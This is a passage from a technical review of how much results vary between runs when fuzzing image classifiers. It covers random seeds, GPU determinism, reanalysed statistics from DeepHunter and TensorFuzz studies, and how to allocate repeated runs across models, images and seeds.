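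Some newer criteria do not have this property. Neural Coverage (NLC), a criterion from 2023, measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that adding images can lower this measure. If a neuron outputs +10 and −10 for two images, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's designers avoid such drops by ignoring new images that would lower the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the images. If the +5 and −5 images come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5, but if they come last, they are ignored and it stays at 100.

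Kim and colleagues measured the size of this effect by computing NLC for the same test images in 20 random orders, using three networks on each of two datasets. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, the lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On the much larger ImageNet, the gap was 7.46% to 10.42%. Without shuffling, the score was identical every time. The gap between the extremes of 20 runs overstates the typical variation. The standard errors that Kim and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 imply a CV of only about 1%, even for the network with the largest gap. Still, two fuzzing runs could produce the same images and report different NLC scores.

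The latent-space criteria in *FuzzInsight* avoid the problem by comparing an altered image only with the image it came from, so the order in which the fuzzer tried other images makes no difference.

### What fixed random seeds achieved in ordinary software

Zhang and colleagues at EURECOM tested how much variation remains when the random seed is fixed. They used AFL++, a successor to AFL, and counted how many inputs it executed in 23 hours. To isolate the effect of the machine, they first modified the fuzzer so that it ran none of the target program's code. The coefficient of variation of the count was 1.8% over 100 runs on their own server and 3.6% over 65 completed runs on Google's cloud.

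They then tested 20 real programs in the cloud. AFL++ rated ten as fully stable, meaning that repeating an input always ran the same code, and the other ten as less stable. For each program, they compared runs with default settings to runs with a fixed random seed, in which AFL++ also took inputs from its queue in order. Most programs had about 100 completed runs with the fixed seed and 50 to 70 with default settings.

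| Program | AFL++ rating | CV with fixed random seed | CV with default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| openssl | stable | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| bloaty | stable | 12.6% | 27.1% |
| zlib | stable | 37.2% | 15.5% |
| harfbuzz | less stable | 5.0% | 17.3% |
| libpcap | less stable | 22.3% | 12.2% |
| sqlite3 | less stable | 106.8% | 130.3% |

Most of the CVs in the third column were far higher than the roughly 4% expected if the random seed had controlled everything except the speed of the machine. On 12 of the 20 programs, the count varied more with the fixed random seed than without it. A statistical test found no significant difference in CV between the two settings, or between stable and less stable programs. The very high values for sqlite3 come from a few extreme runs, since the middle half of its runs lay close together.

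The comparison changed the random seed and the order of the inputs together, so it can't isolate the effect of the seed. It does show that fixing the seed was not enough to make the runs reproducible. Running in the cloud was not the main reason the results still varied. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the fixed-seed runs on their own server, the CV fell to 6.4% for bloaty but rose from 31% to 74% for woff2, a font converter.

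They traced one cause in detail in bloaty, a tool that shows what takes up space in a compiled program. In runs with the same random seed, the lists of inputs that AFL++ generated began to differ after a few seconds, because AFL++ had kept an input in some runs and discarded the identical input in others. Bloaty calls futex, an operating system service for coordinating threads, and this call occasionally failed. The program then took a slightly different path through its code, which AFL++ counted as new coverage, although the program's visible behaviour was the same. AFL++ had still rated bloaty as fully stable because it calculates the rating only from inputs that it has saved.

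Timing can also make runs with the same random seed differ, because fuzzers derived from AFL spend more effort on inputs that run quickly, and a slight delay can change what they try next. Hsieh (2022), in *Toward Reproducible Fuzzing*, a master's thesis from National Taiwan University, reports that AFL++ runs with a fixed seed generated the same inputs at first but later diverged. Hsieh attributes this to timeouts, which occur when an input runs longer than the fuzzer allows. AFL and AFL++ also replace their seed with one from the operating system after every 50,000 to 100,000 random numbers, so setting it once at the start is not enough.

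Hsieh removed these causes from AFL one by one. The modified version, ReAFL, measures effort by counting the blocks of code that an input executes, whereas AFL depends on the clock. This count is the same every time if the program itself is repeatable. ReAFL reproduced complete experiments on five of six programs and took at most 5% longer.

Only some of these causes apply to image classifiers. The picking rules of DeepHunter, TensorFuzz, and Zhang and Sui don't depend on how long the classifier takes, so small delays can't change their choices. A classifier also performs the same sequence of calculations for every image, and a failed futex call would not normally change that sequence. The nearest equivalent is a GPU rounding error that moves a neuron across its threshold. The feedback through the pool applies fully, because these fuzzers also use coverage to decide what to keep.

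A classifier fuzzer with an iteration budget should therefore be much easier to repeat than AFL++. With deterministic GPU settings and a fixed random seed, there is no obvious remaining source of variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues tested only ordinary programs, so their CVs don't show how much fixed-seed runs on a classifier would vary.

### The classifier's own training

The classifier also depends on chance. Training starts from random weights, presents the training images in random order, and often alters them at random. Pham and colleagues fixed the random seeds for all of these steps and trained one large network 16 times on CIFAR-100, using the same software and GPU model. The accuracy of the 16 classifiers still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2% because of the rounding and parallel processing described above. Their accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%.

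A difference of this size changes which images a fuzzer can start from. On a test set of 10,000 images, classifiers with accuracies of 77.3% and 80.2% would provide 7,730 and 8,020 correctly classified starting images. The classifier that recognised the most camels would provide more than twice as many camel images as the one that recognised the fewest.

These figures date from 2020, and the software has changed since. Eryılmaz, Koraş and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Randomness on Reproducibility in Computer Vision*, repeated the exercise with newer tools and 480 training runs. They used CIFAR-10, photographs of cracks in concrete, and mammograms, with five random seeds and two training methods for each. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained with the same random seed differed in accuracy by 0.4% to 1.8%, depending on the seed and the method. On mammograms, the largest difference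 was 4.77%, in a score that measures how well a classifier separates malignant from benign cases. GPU effects on training were still noticeable in 2024, though their size depended strongly on the task.

Variation from training arises when another team trains its own copy of the classifier. An experimenter avoids it by training the classifier once, saving the weights and running every fuzzer on the saved file. Whether repeated runs should include retraining depends on the claim they are meant to support.

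### Making a run repeatable

The experimenter first saves everything that exists before the fuzzer starts, including the classifier's weights and the starting images and their order, then sets the seed of every random generator the program uses. A fuzzer written in Python may draw images with Python's own generator, create noise with the numerical library NumPy, and choose random starting points for gradient steps with PyTorch. Seeding only one of these generators lets the other two vary between runs.

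The versions of these libraries belong in the record too, because the numbers a random seed produces depend on the program that uses it. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) compared two widely used generators across Python, NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow. Using the same seed did not guarantee the same sequence, since libraries can turn that seed into different internal states. Copying the complete internal state did not always make the sequences match either. PyTorch's version of one generator, Philox, could not reproduce the output of the original algorithm at all. Rewriting a fuzzer for another library can therefore change its runs even if the logic and the random seed stay the same.

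For the same reason, an experimenter who wants to pause a run and resume it later has to save the full state of each generator. The state of the Mersenne Twister, the other generator that Bertrand and colleagues tested, consists of 624 numbers and a position among them. Restarting it from its seed would repeat the sequence from the beginning.

The GPU needs separate settings. Pham and colleagues recommend restricting autotune to deterministic methods and loading data with a single process, since parallel processes can deliver images in a varying order. If an operation has no deterministic version on the GPU, the program can run it on a single thread of the main processor. Running every operation that way would remove the problem completely but would be far too slow for large networks. Deterministic GPU settings affect speed much less. In Eryılmaz and colleagues' mammogram experiments, training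 with these settings took between 3% less time and 20% more, though each figure comes from only one deterministic run. The effect on fuzzing might differ, because fuzzing mostly uses a trained network and needs gradients only for some alterations.

The run should then end after a fixed number of iterations. For each iteration, the fuzzer should log which image it picked, which alteration it applied and how strongly, what label the classifier returned, and whether the altered image entered the pool. The experimenter can run the fuzzer twice and compare the logs line by line, much as Zhang and colleagues compared lists of inputs to find the fault in bloaty. The first line that differs points to the cause. If the strength of the alteration differs, some generator probably has no fixed random seed. If the altered image is identical but enters the pool in only one run, rounding is the more likely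 explanation. The failing images are worth saving in any case.

Two matching logs show that the procedure works, but not what another random seed would have produced. Eryılmaz and colleagues made their training deterministic, and with one of their two training methods, the five random seeds gave mammogram scores of 77.2, 78.2, 78.8, 79.4 and 79.7. Anyone with the same machine and software should get the same score for each seed, yet the best and worst seeds are 2.5 points apart. A researcher who had tried only the worst seed would have reported 77.2 and found the same score in every exact repetition.

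Two matching logs show that the procedure works, but they don't show what another random seed would have produced. In the deterministic trainings of Eryılmaz and colleagues, one of the two training methods gave mammogram scores of 77.2, 78.2, 78.8, 79.4 and 79.7 with the five random seeds. Anyone with the same machine and software should get the same score for each seed, yet the best and worst scores are 2.5 points apart. A researcher who had tried only the worst seed would have reported 77.2 and got the same score in every exact repetition.

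## What has been measured about variation between runs

The best figures for how much a new random seed changes a fuzzer's results, with the classifier and starting images fixed, have to be calculated from statistics published in research on choosing starting images. By these figures, the coefficient of variation (CV) of the number of failing images is a few per cent for DeepHunter and mostly between 10% and 20% for TensorFuzz. None of the studies discussed in this section was designed to measure this variation.

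### Which studies repeated their runs

Zhi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Seed Selection for Testing Deep Neural Networks*, ran each configuration five times and averaged the results. Most comparisons of fuzzers for image classifiers report less detail about repeated runs. *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced DeepHunter, does not report how many runs were made or how much their results varied.

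| Study | Runs per configuration | What changed between runs | Spread reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* | not stated | – | none |
| Zhi and colleagues | 5 | the fuzzer's random choices; for randomly selected starting images, the images too | averages, *p* values and effect sizes |
| Zhang and Sui, main comparison | not stated | – | none |
| Zhang and Sui, batch sizes | 5 | the fuzzer's random choices | size classes of the differences only |
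| Vekariya and colleagues | not stated | – | none |

Odena and Goodfellow's ten TensorFuzz runs started from different digits, so the starting image changed along with the random choices. Kim and colleagues isolated one source of variation by using 20 random orders of the same test images, but they were measuring a coverage criterion and did not run a fuzzer.

These studies are too few to show how often researchers repeat their runs. The reviews that counted repeats, by Klees and colleagues and in *SoK*, cover fuzzers for ordinary software. Only one of the four papers in the table reports repeated runs of its main experiment.

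### Five runs on the same starting images

Zhi and colleagues tested whether a fuzzer finds more failures when the experimenter chooses its starting images carefully. They ran seven configurations on four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), SVHN (house numbers), and CIFAR-10. The configurations included DeepHunter and TensorFuzz, each with two coverage criteria, and random testing, which picks images and decides which altered copies to keep without guidance. For the main results, they selected 200 starting images, or 500 on SVHN, and stopped these fuzzers after 5,000 iterations.

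Under one selection rule, Zhi and colleagues started the fuzzer from the images the classifier was least certain about. All five runs used the same starting images and classifier, so only the fuzzer's random choices and any hardware effects could change the result. As a baseline, they drew five random sets of starting images and ran the fuzzer once on each.

The paper prints averages without standard deviations. A companion page, *Time cost of seed selection*, gives variances for MNIST alone. But the paper also reports an effect size for each comparison with the baseline, and these fit Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. (An effect size of 0.88, for instance, stands beside a *p* value of 0.20, which is what a *t* test on five runs per side would give.) With equal numbers of runs,

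$$s_1^2+s_2^2=2\left(\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{d}\right)^2$$

where *x̄*₁ and *x̄*₂ are the two averages and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations. Neither standard deviation can be larger than the square root of the right-hand side, which gives an upper limit for each configuration.

On MNIST, DeepHunter guided by neuron coverage found an average of 8,455 failing images from the uncertain images and 2,424 from the random ones, with *d* = 64.49. Dividing the difference of 6,031 by 64.49 gives 93.5, and multiplying by √2 gives 132, so the five runs on the uncertain images had a standard deviation of at most 132, or 1.6% of their average. The same calculation gives the following limits for the other configurations.

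| Configuration | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter, neuron coverage | 2% | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| DeepHunter, sections of each neuron's range | 4% | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| TensorFuzz, neuron coverage | 16% | 21% | 12% | 18% |
| TensorFuzz, sections of each neuron's range | 19% | 19% | 9% | 16% |
| Random testing | 16% | 11% | 11% | 14% |

*Highest CV of the number of failing images, with fixed starting images, that is compatible with the averages and effect sizes of Zhi and colleagues.*

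The true figures could be much lower than these limits, except in some configurations where a lower limit can also be calculated. Zhi and colleagues also compared the random baseline with starting images chosen by the size of the classifier's gradient. The baseline's variance enters both comparisons, so subtracting one equation from the other removes it and leaves a lower limit. For TensorFuzz with neuron coverage on MNIST, the standard deviation on the uncertain images is between 845 and 945, with an average of 5,780 failing images, which gives a CV of 15% to 16%. For DeepHunter, the standard deviation is between 93 and 132, a CV of 1.1% to 1.6%.

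If failing images turned up independently at a steady rate, a count of 8,455 would have a standard deviation of about √8,455, or 92. DeepHunter's runs varied hardly more than that. The same rule gives 76 for TensorFuzz's average of 5,780, but the actual spread was at least 11 times as large. A few early events therefore probably decided much of what a TensorFuzz run found later. This is likely because TensorFuzz picks images from a reservoir that favours the newest ones. Random testing has no reservoir, but the limits on its spread are similar. It keeps altered copies at random, which may also let the descendants of a few images take over the pool.

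Zhi and colleagues attribute some weak *p* values to the very large variance of TensorFuzz's results. They also warn on their companion page that five groups of data may be too few for the *p* values to be accurate.

The limits are also uncertain because a standard deviation from five runs is a rough estimate, and the true value can easily be half or twice as large. The published tables also contain mistakes. On CIFAR-10, one effect size for TensorFuzz is positive although the method in question found fewer failing images than the baseline. Zhi and colleagues also compared their rules with starting images chosen as in an earlier tool, DeepMetis. Some of those effect sizes on SVHN would require a larger spread than any five counts with the reported average can have, so the limits above don't use them. For DLFuzz, which Zhi and colleagues also tested, the calculation gives limits between 16%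 and 34%, which are too loose to be useful. The contrast between DeepHunter and TensorFuzz is more reliable than any single entry because it appears on all four datasets and under both criteria.

A single run can therefore be good enough for comparing versions of one fuzzer and nearly useless for another. If two versions of DeepHunter truly differ by 10% and each has a coefficient of variation (CV) of 3%, single runs would put them in the wrong order about 1% of the time. For two versions of TensorFuzz with the same difference and a CV of 16%, this would happen 33% of the time.

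These measurements make DeepHunter's original results look more solid. Under five of its six criteria, the fuzzer found between 6,100 and 7,900 failing images on one network, a range of about 26%. If the five criteria were equally good and the CV were 6%, the highest limit for DeepHunter in the table, the range would typically be 14%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole range, provided that a 24-hour run varies about as much as one of 5,000 iterations.

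Coverage varied less than the number of failures. Applying the same calculation to the coverage results for DeepHunter, TensorFuzz and random testing gives 24 limits, and 22 of them are below 5%. The exceptions, both for neuron coverage on CIFAR-10, are TensorFuzz at 10% and random testing at 8%. An experimenter who used the spread in coverage to choose the number of runs for a comparison of failure counts would usually make too few.

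### What new starting images add

The starting images can matter far more than the random seed. On MNIST, DeepHunter with neuron coverage found 2,256 failing images when it started from the images the classifier was most certain about, and 8,583, nearly four times as many, when it started from images chosen by gradient. Those sets were chosen deliberately, and two random draws from the same test set would normally differ much less. For the five randomly drawn sets on MNIST, the effect sizes imply a CV of at most 4% for DeepHunter and 14% for TensorFuzz, even though both the images and the fuzzer's random choices changed each time.

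A second experiment shows the results for individual sets of starting images. *DeepHyperion*, an earlier test generator, starts with a randomly picked digit and chooses images that differ as much as possible in features such as boldness and rotation. Zhi and colleagues used this rule to make five sets of 200 MNIST images and ran DeepHunter, TensorFuzz, DLFuzz and random testing on each. The figures below are average numbers of failing images when neuron coverage guided DeepHunter and TensorFuzz.

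| Set of starting images | DeepHunter | TensorFuzz | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,668 | 1,577 | 331 |
| 2 | 2,782 | 3,897 | 447 |
| 3 | 2,537 | 1,948 | 272 |
| 4 | 2,397 | 2,109 | 418 |
| 5 | 2,654 | 2,097 | 346 |
| CV across sets | 6% | 39% | 19% |

DeepHunter beats TensorFuzz on four of the five sets but clearly loses on set 2. A study that used only set 2 would have reported that TensorFuzz finds 40% more failures. If the images in set 2 caused this result, averaging over repeated runs on that set would not have corrected it. The images may not have been the cause, because TensorFuzz's results vary so much between runs that one or two exceptional runs could have raised its average on set 2. Across the other four sets, TensorFuzz's coefficient of variation (CV) is 13%.

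Which fuzzer found more failing images also depended on how Zhi and colleagues selected the starting images. With randomly drawn starting images, TensorFuzz found more than DeepHunter on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 when neuron coverage guided both. With the images the classifier was least certain about, DeepHunter found more on all three. On Fashion-MNIST, TensorFuzz averaged 11,215 failing images and DeepHunter 7,794 with random starting images, compared with 15,443 and 19,848 with the least certain ones. Anyone claiming that one fuzzer is better therefore needs to say which starting images the claim applies to.

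Using more starting images did not stabilize TensorFuzz's results either. In *Time cost of seed selection*, Zhi and colleagues tried randomly selected sets of 100 to 5,000 images. Under neuron coverage, the number of distinct failures levelled off for DeepHunter and random testing as the sets grew, but for TensorFuzz it fluctuated and sometimes fell. A fall could have a systematic cause, such as a fixed number of iterations spread over more images, but averaging a few highly variable runs would also produce an irregular curve.

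### Five runs without a published spread

Zhang and Sui made five independent runs per configuration when they tested batch sizes on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They reported the results as a grid of symbols showing which configuration in each pair did better and by how much, measured in Cohen's *d*. They did not publish averages or standard deviations for these runs.

By common convention a *d* of 0.8 is large, but Zhang and Sui call a difference small from 6, medium from 9 and large from 13. They chose these thresholds to suit their data. Anything below 6 gets the symbol for "equal", and their two batch variants received this symbol at every batch size. Zhang and Sui describe the variants as showing no statistically significant difference, but the symbol alone does not establish that they perform alike. If the true difference were five standard deviations, a single run of each variant would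 rank them correctly more than 99.9% of the time, and the grid would still mark them as equal.

In the grid, any two different batch sizes differed by at least six standard deviations, so the variation between runs was small compared with the effect of batch size. That variation cannot be expressed as a percentage without the averages. If the per-pixel variant also led by 9% in these five runs, as it did on TinyImageNet in the main comparison, the CV must have been above about 1.5% for the pair to count as equal.

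Zhang and Sui's other experiments may contain an accidental repeat. They ran both variants on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet for the main comparison and again to test six values of the factor that sets the step size. The main results should be close to those for one of the six values. On TinyImageNet, however, the per-pixel variant found 25,274 failing images in the main comparison and at most 23,905 with any of the six values, a difference of 6%. On CIFAR-100, the main result was 3% above the highest of the six. The main comparison may have used a value between those tested, or a faster machine, which would find more failing images within each run's time limit. Still, these gaps between nearly identical configurations are as large as the differences the study reports between the two variants.

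### Eighty-four configurations and no stated repeats

Vekariya and colleagues combined seven coverage criteria with three rules for picking the next image and tested all 21 combinations on MNIST, SVHN, traffic signs (GTSRB) and CIFAR-100, for a total of 84 configurations. The paper doesn't report the number of runs or the random seeds, and its discussion of threats to validity doesn't mention randomness. The instructions published with the code don't mention the number of runs or seeds either. It is safest to treat each reported number as the result of a single run.

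Some differences between picking rules are so large that variation between runs hardly matters. Averaged over all datasets and criteria, the failure rate was 7.0% with TensorFuzz's picking rule, 64.6% with DeepHunter's and 77.6% with Equalized Sampling, which Vekariya and colleagues propose. The failure rate would need a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points between runs for TensorFuzz's rule to come out higher than DeepHunter's in even 5% of single-run comparisons.

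TensorFuzz's selection rule also explains the low figure. Only one pick in six comes from the whole pool, so the fuzzer makes about 2,500 such picks in 15,000 iterations of one pick each. Nearly all the other picks go to recent additions, which soon consist of altered copies. Even if the 2,500 picks were all of different starting images, they would reach only about a quarter of the 9,860 MNIST images and a tenth of the 24,166 SVHN images, so no random seed could bring this rule to 65%.

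The gap between the other two rules varies by dataset. (Two of the figures below, for Equalized Sampling on MNIST and for DeepHunter's rule on CIFAR-100, follow from the published averages.)

| Dataset | Starting images | DeepHunter's rule | Equalized Sampling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9,860 | 63.6% | 79.0% | 15.4 |
| SVHN | 24,166 | 48.1% | 48.8% | 0.7 |
| GTSRB | 12,593 | 65.0% | 83.1% | 18.1 |
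| CIFAR-100 | 7,400 | 81.7% | 99.4% | 17.7 |

On three datasets the gap is at least 15 points. Results would have to vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6.6 points for the smallest of these gaps to have a 5% chance of reversing, and the paper contains no evidence of variation that large. On SVHN the gap is 0.7 points. If each starting image had the same independent chance of yielding a failure, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, so a gap of 0.7 would not be unusual. Vekariya and colleagues call the two results nearly the same, and there is no good reason to rank the rules on this dataset.

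They suggest that many SVHN images failed to trigger new coverage under either rule. A simpler explanation is the budget of 15,000 iterations, which, at one pick per iteration, can reach at most 62% of the 24,166 starting images. Equalized Sampling found failures for 11,798 images, or 79% of the 15,000 it could have picked at most. That matches its failure rate on MNIST, where the budget was large enough to pick every image. The two rules might well give different results on SVHN if the fuzzer ran for 30,000 iterations. Repeating the 15,000-iteration runs could only confirm the tie at that budget.

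#### How much a changed setting says about luck

One experiment in the study resembles a set of repeats. Vekariya and colleagues varied Equalized Sampling's limit on alterations per starting image, normally 100, from 50 to 250, and the failure rate changed by only ±1%. If each run used new random numbers, the ±1% includes the effect of chance as well as that of the limit, so chance would have little influence on the failure rate.

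But the runs may have shared a random seed. In that case, two runs with different limits would be identical until the fuzzer first reached the lower limit. With 15,000 picks for 7,400 to 24,166 starting images, the average image gets between 0.6 and 2 picks, so most images never come near a limit of 50. The small change would then show that the limit rarely applies, and would not measure how much results vary between random seeds. Vekariya and colleagues also ran this check with only one coverage criterion, the distance from the class average, and one of the three picking rules.

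#### Whether seven criteria can replace seven runs

Each failure rate above is an average over seven coverage criteria, which Vekariya and colleagues combined because the rates differed very little between them. If the criterion has no effect on the failure rate, seven runs with different criteria measure the variation between runs as well as seven runs with the same one. If it has a small effect, the differences between the seven rates include both that effect and chance, so they overstate the variation between runs. Either way, the close agreement between the rates is evidence that the comparison of picking rules is stable.

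This holds only if the seven runs used different random numbers. A shared seed could favour one rule in all seven, and averaging would not remove that advantage. All seven runs also used the same classifier for each dataset, so they can't show whether a separately trained copy would give the same result.

Averaging helps when comparing the picking rules because each rule has seven results per dataset. It does not help with a claim about one combination, such as "this criterion works best with that rule". Each combination has only one run per dataset, so nobody can tell a real interaction between criterion and rule from an unusually good run. Each criterion has three results per dataset, one for each picking rule, but the rules differ so much that the experimenter has to compare the criteria within each rule and then check whether the differences agree.

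One measure of coverage is the share of 1,000 levels of improbability that the failing images reach, judged by their latent vectors. On MNIST, fuzzing guided by the distance from the class average reached 41.0%, and fuzzing guided by distances to the nearest training images reached 20.1%. On the other three datasets, the two criteria were within 3 points of each other. MNIST may be a special case, or one of the two MNIST runs may have been unusual, and a few more runs of both would have shown which.

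In another suspiciously similar pair of MNIST results, the runs guided by likelihood and by nearest-neighbour distance match to two decimal places on four neuron-based measures but differ by 11.5 points on the improbability measure. Two independent runs would hardly ever agree on all four. A copying error could explain the match, but readers can't check this from the averages in the paper.

#### Differences after retraining

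Vekariya and colleagues also retrained each classifier on the failing images and measured its accuracy on failing images from runs with other criteria. Accuracy averaged 2.8% before retraining and rose by 61.5 to 86.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset, gains too large to be due to luck.

After retraining on the failures from TensorFuzz's picking rule, accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 test images fell by 42.8 points, whereas with Equalized Sampling it rose by 3.4. The gain on new failing images from CIFAR-100 was 6.7 points higher with Equalized Sampling than with DeepHunter's rule. Retraining adds randomness of its own, so this smaller difference needs more caution. Pham and colleagues' 16 identically trained CIFAR-100 classifiers differed by up to 2.9 points in accuracy on ordinary test images, and accuracy on failing images may vary more. The 6.7 points are an average over seven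 criteria, which reduces this variation, so the difference is probably not all chance. The two rules were close on MNIST and GTSRB, and DeepHunter's was slightly ahead on SVHN. These differences are too small to rank the rules without repeated fuzzing and retraining.

### Steady failure rates and changing failures

A failure rate can be almost the same in every run while the images behind it change. Take a method that treats each starting image separately, such as an adversarial attack that begins at a random point near the image and follows the gradient. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that a run finds a failure for image *i*. The number of images with a failure, *F*, then has the variance

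$$\operatorname{Var}(F)=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

Two runs disagree about image *i* if only one of them finds a failure, which has probability 2*p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*). The expected number of disagreements, *D*, is therefore twice the variance. Three invented cases with 1,000 starting images and an average failure rate of 60% illustrate this.

| Chance of a failure per image | Standard deviation of the failure rate | Images on which two runs disagree | Failures from one run that recur in the next |
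|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every image | 1.5 points | 480 | 60% |
| certain for 500, 50% for 200, none for 300 | 0.7 points | 100 | 92% |
| certain for 600, none for 400 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In the first case, most pairs of runs would have failure rates within about 2 points of each other but different outcomes for nearly half the images. Adding images reduces the variation in the failure rate, but not the share of images whose outcomes differ between runs. With 10,000 starting images, each with a 60% chance of failure, the standard deviation of the failure rate falls to 0.5 points, but two runs still have different outcomes for about 48% of the images.

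Experimenters can use the relation between disagreements and variance to estimate the spread from only two runs. They count the starting images on which the runs disagree, halve that number and take the square root. If two runs disagree on 128 images, the standard deviation of *F* is about 8. Comparing only the two failure rates gives a far worse estimate, because they can be close by chance. The disagreement count gives too low an estimate for guided fuzzers, because the images compete for picks and one early success can change the outcome for many others.

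The SVHN results of Vekariya and colleagues could hide large differences of this kind in which starting images fail from run to run. DeepHunter's rule found failures for 48% of the starting images, and the budget was too small to pick every image. If chance alone decided which images the fuzzer reached, two runs could both have a 48% failure rate but share only about half of their failing starting images. This would not affect a comparison of failure rates, but a team collecting failing images for retraining would get a different set from each run, and a team checking whether a particular image has a failure nearby could get a different answer.

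A saved failing image does not always fail again. When Vekariya and colleagues tested the original classifiers on the collected failing images, accuracy should have been zero, because the classifiers had given every image a wrong label during fuzzing. It was 0.4% on CIFAR-100, 2.7% on MNIST and 7.1% on SVHN. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. One possible cause is the rounding of pixel values when the images were saved, which can move an image that lies just across the boundary between two labels back to the correct side.

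## Deciding what each repeat should change

An experimenter with time for ten runs must decide what to change between them. Changing only the random seed is easiest, but the experimenter can also draw new starting images, retrain the classifier, or move to another architecture or dataset. Each change suits a different question. In the table and the text below, "model" means one trained classifier with its saved weights.

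| What changes with each repeat | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Model and starting images | Was the result luck in the picks and alterations? |
| Starting images and random seed | Model | Does the result hold for other images? |
| Model, starting images and random seed | Architecture, training data and training recipe | Does it hold for other models from the same recipe? |
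| Architecture or dataset | The fuzzers and their settings | Does it generalise? |

Suppose fuzzer A beats fuzzer B on one MNIST model, starting from 200 digits. Runs with new random seeds show whether A won through lucky choices of which digits to alter and how. They can't show whether A would win on 200 other digits, because the original set may contain many slanted 7s that suit A's rotations. Runs on new sets of digits test this, but only for this model. A model retrained by the same recipe will have other weak spots, since training is random. Retraining has to start from scratch to capture all of this variation. Fine-tuning copies of one pretrained network captures less of it, as David Picard warns in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, because the copies share the pretrained weights.

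### How the variation adds up

Biologists face the same choice when they measure several cells from each of several mice, and measure each cell several times. Altman and Krzywinski (2015), in *Sources of Variation*, give the rule for the error of the overall average: divide the variance of each source by the number of times the experiment samples that source independently. With models, sets of images and runs in place of mice, cells and measurements, the rule becomes

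$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean})=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{image}}}{m\,i}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{m\,i\,r}$$

for *m* models, *i* image samples per model and *r* runs per sample. Here σ<sub>model</sub> is the standard deviation between models, σ<sub>image</sub> the one between image samples on the same model, and σ<sub>run</sub> the one between runs on the same model and images. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one.

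Suppose a fuzzer's failure rate has a standard deviation of 4 points between models, 2 points between image samples and 3 points between runs. Ten runs on one model and one sample give a standard error of √(16 + 4 + 9/10), or 4.6 points. One run on each of ten models, each with its own sample, gives √((16 + 4 + 9)/10), or 1.7 points. A thousand runs on the single model and sample would still give about 4.5 points, because more runs reduce only the between-run term.

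The standard error is 1.7 only if each of the ten models has its own sample of images. If they all shared one sample, and its images were equally easy for every model, the experiment would have sampled the images only once, and the standard error would be √(1.6 + 4 + 0.9), or 2.5. For a fixed number of runs, changing everything in every run always gives the smallest error. *ParamILS* (2014), which describes a tool for tuning algorithms, follows the same principle when estimating an algorithm's average performance, preferring one run on each of many problems to many runs on one.

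Ten runs on a single model also give a misleading impression of precision. Their results scatter by about 3 points, so an experimenter who divides by √10 reports a standard error of 0.9, which is almost five times too small for a claim about the training recipe. Blainey, Krzywinski and Altman (2014), in *Replication*, call such repeats pseudoreplicates. In their simulated experiment, 48 cells from a single mouse were worth only about two independent measurements. The same calculation here divides the variance of a single result (29) by the variance of the average (20.9), so the ten runs on one model are worth 1.4 independent ones.

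Many researchers change only the initial weights between repeats. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues tested this practice in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) by training networks for five tasks. They found that up to 100 such repeats estimated a method's average performance no better than about two repeats that changed everything, including the division of the data and the tuning of the settings. On most of the tasks, the repeats that changed only the initial weights did even worse.

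Repeats can remove only part of the variance in tests of language models on programming tasks, too. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations between 0.59 and 0.95, depending on the model. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks, which running the same tasks again can't reduce. Repeats could therefore remove at most 41% of the variance for one model and 5% for another. These figures don't carry over to fuzzers, whose runs can vary far more, as TensorFuzz's do.

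### When only one model matters

Ten runs on one model are still the right design for a team that cares only about that model. Suppose a carmaker is about to install a particular traffic-sign classifier. If it is 4 points more fragile than the average model from its recipe, the team wants its estimate to include those 4 points. The term σ²<sub>model</sub> drops out of the formula because the team isn't estimating an average over models. If the team also cares only about one fixed set of images, such as a set it fuzzes again after every software update, σ²<sub>image</sub> drops out too. The correct standard error is then 3/√10, or 0.9 points.

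Each way of spending ten runs is best for one kind of claim:

| Ten runs spent on | Claim about the recipe | Claim about one model, any images | Claim about one model and one set of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one sample | 4.6 | 2.2 | **0.9** |
| One model, ten samples | 4.2 | **1.1** | 3.0 |
| Ten models, one sample each | **1.7** | 3.6 | 3.0 |

*Standard errors in percentage points for the invented case. Where a design covers more models or images than the claim does, the figure uses only the runs that match the claim.*

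The ten-model design does badly in the last two columns because it includes only one run on the model that the carmaker will install. Testers also can't always use this design. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that a tester who buys access to a model, or receives it as a competition entry, can't retrain it and so can vary only the test data.

The images are rarely as fixed as the model, because an installed classifier will have to classify signs that are not in any test set. Most testers of a single model therefore need the middle column, where new images for every run are the better choice. Even the full set of correctly classified MNIST test images that Vekariya and colleagues used is a sample of all the digits that people write. But with 9,860 images and a failure rate of 79%, sampling the images adds a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points if the images behave independently.

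### Giving both fuzzers the same models and images

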